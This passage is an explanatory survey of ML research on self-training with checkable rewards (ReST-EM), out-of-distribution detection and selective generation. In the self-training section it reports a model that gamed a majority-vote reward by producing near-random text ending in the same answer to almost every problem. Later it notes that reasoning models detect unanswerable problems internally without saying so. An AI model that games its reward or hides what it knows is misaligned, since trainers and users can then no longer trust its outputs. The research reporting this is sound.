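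Yixin Liu and colleagues also trained the model as an evaluator to select better solutions. It scores a candidate solution to a problem by the probability it gives to "correct" rather than "incorrect" as the next word. Choosing the highest-scoring of all 64 solutions gave 57.0% accuracy on the 500 test problems. Limiting the choice to solutions with one of the eight most common final answers raised this to 58.8%, a gain of nine problems, probably because it removed odd solutions that the evaluator overrated. With a smaller PaLM 2 model, the evaluator did worse than plain voting.

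The team also considered a SLiC-style loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They suspected it would work poorly for mathematics, because a few tokens can decide whether a long solution is right, while the sequence likelihood depends on every token. Instead, they trained the model to write solutions, then to evaluate them, then briefly to write them again. This raised single-attempt accuracy from 35.6% to 37.6%, a gain of ten problems. They left the use of the model's own solutions as training data for future work.

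### ReST-EM

Two months later, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, did just that. This was a much larger project, with about 40 authors, and the paper lists Peter J. Liu among those who took part in project discussions. Their method, ReST-EM, simplifies an earlier one called ReST (reinforced self-training):

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each MATH problem, or 64 programs for each problem in APPS, a programming dataset.
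2. A script discards the incorrect ones and keeps at most ten per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.
3. The team fine-tunes the original pretrained model on what is left.
4. The fine-tuned model writes the solutions for the next round.

Each round starts again from the pretrained model, so the effects of successive fine-tunings do not accumulate. In a programming comparison, continuing from the previous round's model did about as well on APPS but clearly worse on HumanEval, a benchmark outside the training data.

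"EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. Let $p$ be the current model and let $r(x, y)$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The first step finds the distribution $q$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log r(x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

This has the form of the RLHF objective, with $\log r$ as the reward, $\beta = 1$ and the current model in place of the SFT model. The solution therefore has the same form as well:

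$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x, y)\, p(y \mid x).$$

RSO's target multiplies the model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, while ReST-EM's multiplies them by 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. If the model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, each correct solution becomes four times as probable after normalization. To sample from $q$, one samples from the model and discards the incorrect solutions, so a problem that the model never solves contributes no training data. The second step fits the model to the remaining samples by ordinary fine-tuning.

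Unlike RSO, ReST-EM does not use the losing answers. Training only on the selected answers did badly in the RSO experiments, where a model fine-tuned on the best-scoring sample won 53.8% of TL;DR comparisons and one fine-tuned on every sample above a threshold won 34.4%. It probably works better in ReST-EM because a solution that passes the correctness check at least has the right answer, while the top-scoring summary may be only slightly better than the rest.

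ReST-EM raised accuracy on MATH by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for PaLM 2-L. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Part of the improvement could come from training on up to ten solutions per problem, while the human data have one. To check this, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems and trained on one solution to each, written either by a person or by the model. The model's solutions still gave the better result. The team suggests this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway, which resembles RSO's argument for sampled pairs.

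The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L was more likely than the original to solve a problem at least once, for every number of attempts tested, which suggests that training the model on its own correct solutions did not make it repeat just a few of them. Its accuracy with majority voting over 64 solutions was 48.8%, up from 44.0% for the original. Performance on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, did not fall noticeably.

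The value of repeated rounds is less certain. PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% on MATH after three rounds, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. These are single training runs, and another test gave slightly worse results with 4,000 problems than with 2,000, so the 1.6-point gap may be noise. On APPS, test accuracy fell after the first round while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems and MATH has 7,500.

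### Limits of the check

The method needs problems, which people have to write or collect for each new task, and an automatic way to judge the solutions. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a check; summarization, for instance, has no answer key.

Even for mathematics, the check covers only the final answer. Yixin Liu and colleagues show a neat, detailed GPT-4 solution that gives the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000 as 320,000, which is larger than 200,000. Checking the answer catches that mistake, but it accepts a solution whose errors cancel out, and fine-tuning then teaches the model the faulty reasoning. An earlier method, STaR, handled hard problems by showing the model the correct answer and asking for a solution that leads to it. When Singh and colleagues tried this, it produced many more solutions with the right answer and wrong reasoning, so they left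 it out of ReST-EM.

### Later work on checkable and self-assigned rewards

The correctness check has since become standard in reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest main type of training after pretraining, alongside SFT and preference training. The open model Tülu 3 and then DeepSeek R1 were milestones in its adoption. Unlike ReST-EM, this method draws fresh answers throughout training and learns from incorrect answers as well as correct ones. In a simple version, each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the correct ones get +0.75 and the incorrect ones -0.25, where ReST-EM would give them 1 and 0. Selecting samples and fine-tuning on them remains in use, sometimes after such reinforcement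 learning, according to Manning.

Other researchers have tried self-training without an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those that agreed with the majority. On two of three training sets, MATH and past AIME competition problems, the model's peak accuracy on unseen competition problems matched that of training with the true answers. On the third, the harder DAPO set, it reached about 75% of that level after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees agreement and therefore the full reward. Longer training on MATH also led to a collapse.

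Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse. Stopping training at peak performance works, but finding the peak requires some problems with known answers (1% of the dataset was enough). Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably. Taking the majority answers once from the original model, without updating them, kept training stable and performed about as well as the updated votes did at their peak.

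## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and withholding unreliable answers

ReST-EM can discard wrong solutions because a script checks them against the right answer. In everyday use, there is no right answer to check against, so unreliable outputs have to be detected another way. One sign that an output may be wrong is that the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Liu worked on detecting such inputs for a problem in biology before any of the preference papers.

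### When unfamiliar inputs look more likely

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues wanted to identify bacteria from short DNA fragments. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown. A classifier may assign these sequences to a known class with high confidence.

An intuitive way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train a generative model on familiar data and flag any input to which it assigns a low likelihood. Other researchers had already found that this can fail badly. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, assigns higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers (SVHN) than to new CIFAR-10 photographs.

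Ren and colleagues traced the failure to the background of the inputs. An image's log-likelihood is a sum over its pixels, and easily predicted background pixels can dominate the total. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes on black backgrounds, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood. A model trained on these pictures therefore gives a high likelihood to handwritten digits, which are mostly black. In DNA sequences, the share of G and C has a similar effect.

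Their remedy uses a second model to measure the background:

1. Train a full model on the familiar data.
2. Copy the data and replace each pixel or DNA letter, with a fixed probability (10% to 30% in most experiments), by a random alternative. This destroys most of the specific patterns but keeps much of the general background.
3. Train a background model with the same architecture on the altered copy.
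4. Score each new input by

$$\log p_{\text{full}}(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x).$$

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels, and the score reflects only the patterns specific to the familiar data. Suppose a familiar input has a log-likelihood of -900 under the full model and -1,000 under the background model, and an unfamiliar input has -850 and -860. The unfamiliar input has the higher likelihood under the full model, but subtracting the background log-likelihood gives a score of 100 for the familiar input and 10 for the unfamiliar one.

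### Tests on images and genomes

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means familiar inputs tend to get the more suspicious scores. In the example above, with one input of each kind, raw likelihood has an AUROC of 0 and the ratio has 1.

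| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.946 |
| Known bacteria | Later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.697 |

The best rival on CIFAR-10 was an ensemble of 20 classifiers, which needs labelled images, while the ratio does not.

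For the genome test, Ren and colleagues built a dataset based on the order in which classes of bacteria were discovered. The models trained on ten classes known before 2011 and had to detect 250-letter DNA fragments from 60 classes first discovered after 2016. The researchers used another 60 classes, discovered between those dates, to choose settings such as the alteration rate. The best result at the time was an AUROC of 0.755, which would still be hard to rely on because a threshold that classifies 80% of one group correctly gets 47% of the other wrong.

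The results also depend on how the settings are chosen. For the clothing images, Ren and colleagues tuned the settings on a third dataset of unfamiliar images. When they tuned them only on artificially altered clothing images, the AUROC was 0.958.

### Is likelihood the right quantity?

Two other papers explained the same failure differently. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributed it to simpler images getting higher likelihoods, and proposed a correction that also amounts to a likelihood ratio. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) pointed out that the most probable point need not resemble a typical sample. For example, the density of a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 100 units away.

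Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argued that even a perfect model would not help, because probability density depends on how the data are represented. For example, if numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 0.1 and 0.9 have equal density. If one stores their squares instead, the density at 0.01 is nine times the density at 0.81, although the squares carry the same information. A ratio of two densities avoids this problem, since both change by the same factor. But using a ratio requires guessing a background distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

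Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defended the ratio as the correct method rather than a patch. If both the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are known, the Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that no other test misses fewer unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. In practice the unfamiliar distribution is unknown, so the background model substitutes for it, and they left open which substitutes work against many kinds of unfamiliar data. Randomly altered inputs may be a poor choice, because *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) found that detectors relying on generated outliers were vulnerable.

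Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In one of their experiments, detection steadily improved as a model of familiar image features was made less accurate. But the quantity they say a detector should compute, $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})/p(x)$, is itself a likelihood ratio, so they disagree with Zhang and Wischik mostly about whether anyone can describe the unfamiliar inputs well enough in advance.

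A fine-tuned language model's pretrained version can serve as the background model, because it has already seen a very wide range of text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the two models' likelihoods in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. The method needs no further training, and its score is close in form to DPO's implied reward.

### From unfamiliar inputs to poor outputs

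A summarizer or translator raises a further question, because what matters is the quality of the text it writes. The natural score is perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the output. A model that gives each token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

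Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) showed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that perplexity can be low even when the input is unfamiliar and the output is poor. They fine-tuned PEGASUS on BBC articles. Its average perplexity was lower for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC articles, although it summarized some of the CNN and Daily Mail articles as "All images are copyrighted".

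Their alternative, on which Liu was again a co-author, uses the model's internal representations. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and averaging these lists over a text gives one vector $z$. From the training texts one computes the mean vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance is then

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

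A deviation adds more to the distance in directions where the training texts vary little. If $z$ is 4 units from the mean in a direction with a standard deviation of 2, that adds 4 to the distance. The same deviation adds 64 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

As in the 2019 method, the score then subtracts a background term, here the distance to the centre of a broad collection of web pages. A positive result means the text looks more like general web text than like the training data. One can compute this relative distance for the input or the output. The table shows the output version, along with crowd workers' ratings, from 1 to 5, of 100 summaries per dataset. Summaries of BBC articles averaged 3.5.

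| Unfamiliar data | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, relative distance | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.424 | 0.958 | 3.1 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 2.3 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 | 1.9 |

The distance detects all three datasets, but the CNN and Daily Mail summaries are nearly as good as the BBC ones, so refusing every unfamiliar input would discard useful output. In English-French translation, the input distance had an AUROC of about 0.8 or more on eight of nine test sets, but only 0.389 on legal texts. Failing to detect the legal texts did no harm, since their translations scored highest on an automatic quality measure.

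### Choosing which outputs to withhold

Ren and colleagues therefore turned to selective generation, which withholds the outputs with the lowest predicted quality. They compared each score with human ratings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and around 0 if they are unrelated. Perplexity's correlation was 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chats. The output distance had a correlation of only 0.053 within the BBC articles but 0.385 across all four datasets, compared with 0.300 for perplexity. The output distance mainly identifies the kinds of text that the model handles badly, while perplexity helps to rank outputs on familiar text.

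Adding each output's percentile ranks on the two scores raised the overall correlation to 0.415. A separate model that checks whether a summary agrees with its source reached 0.381 and used much more computation.

Removing the worst-scoring outputs step by step and plotting the average quality of the rest shows the practical effect. With equal numbers from the four datasets, withholding exactly the Reddit and chat summaries would remove half the outputs and raise the average rating from about 2.7 to 3.3. The combined score came fairly close to this, removing Reddit and chat summaries first and keeping nearly all the news summaries until it had withheld 30% of the total. It gave the highest quality at almost every withholding rate, but the area under the curve rose only from 0.458 with perplexity to 0.478. In translation, the distance alone did worse than perplexity unless more than about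 65% of outputs were withheld.

Li and colleagues' criticism also applies to distances of this kind, because a network may never learn the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its representations of dogs overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The criticism has less force for PEGASUS, because its representations are far richer and its background term uses outside data. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) likewise reports that text from other domains can be detected near-perfectly using the representations of pretrained language models, and that detection is worse after fine-tuning.

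### Letting the model judge its own answers

Distances are harder to use with large general-purpose models because their training data are too vast to summarize in this way. Sequence likelihood can't replace them because, as the SLiC work had found, it tracks quality poorly. But earlier research had shown that large models are fairly well calibrated when the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. Answers given 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), also co-written by Liu, turned the assessment of free-form answers into questions with single-token answers.

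The model first writes four answers to a question. In the multiple-choice format, it sees them labelled with letters and picks the best. The probability of the chosen letter is an unreliable measure of confidence because two correct answers may get 0.45 each, where a single correct one would have got 0.9, and because the model has to pick one even if all four are wrong. Adding a "None of the above" option helps with the second problem. In the true-false format, the model sees one answer and judges whether it is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe". The score is the probability of "Yes".

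A hybrid method selects an answer by multiple choice, then scores it by subtracting the probability of "None of the above" from the answer's probability of "Yes". For example, an answer with a "Yes" probability of 0.8 and a "None of the above" probability of 0.3 scores 0.5.

The table gives results for PaLM 2-L on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). The AUROC here is the chance that a good answer scores higher than a bad one.

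| Score | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUROC | TL;DR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.2% | 0.398 | 0.498 |
| Likelihood per token | 52.8% | 0.501 | 0.532 |
| Multiple choice | 58.3% | 0.532 | 0.467 |
| True-false | 59.1% | 0.738 | 0.523 |
| Hybrid with "None of the above" | 58.1% | 0.753 | 0.521 |

On TruthfulQA the improvement is large, and the simple true-false question accounts for nearly all of it. On summaries, self-evaluation hardly beats chance, and likelihood per token does slightly better than the hybrid. The best variant, a true-false question that also shows the other candidates, scored 0.552. Noisy labels may partly explain this, since they came from the SLiC-HF reward model, which predicts human preferences imperfectly. Another possible reason is that summaries are rarely just right or wrong. With GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the hybrid without "None of the above"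 scored only 0.517, so the method depends heavily on the model. Self-evaluation also adds one to two times the original inference time.

### Do current models know when to abstain?

Newer models are much more capable, but they have not improved as much at abstaining. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science.

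Models seem to have some of the information they need to withhold unreliable answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally detect when a problem has no solution but often don't indicate this in their answers. Training for helpfulness may contribute, since earlier studies cited in *PhantomBench* (2026) found that it suppresses refusals even on unanswerable questions. Models can also be trained directly to abstain, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes one that learned to give "I don't know" as its final answer.

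Another option is to state in the prompt how sure the model should be before it answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) discusses a scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns a stated amount $t$. A model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. Suppose $t$ is 0.9 and a model answers 60 of 100 questions, 80% of them correctly. It earns 48 points for its answers and 36 for its abstentions, a total of 84. It would have earned 90 by abstaining every time.

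Four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more often as the threshold $t$ rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a policy of always abstaining because too many of their answers were wrong. Open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters barely responded to the threshold, even when the prompt supplied the probability that their answer was correct. The study also applied the threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated true-false score much like the one Ren and colleagues used. The results of comparing such scores with the models' own decisions changed with the model checkpoint and the grading method.
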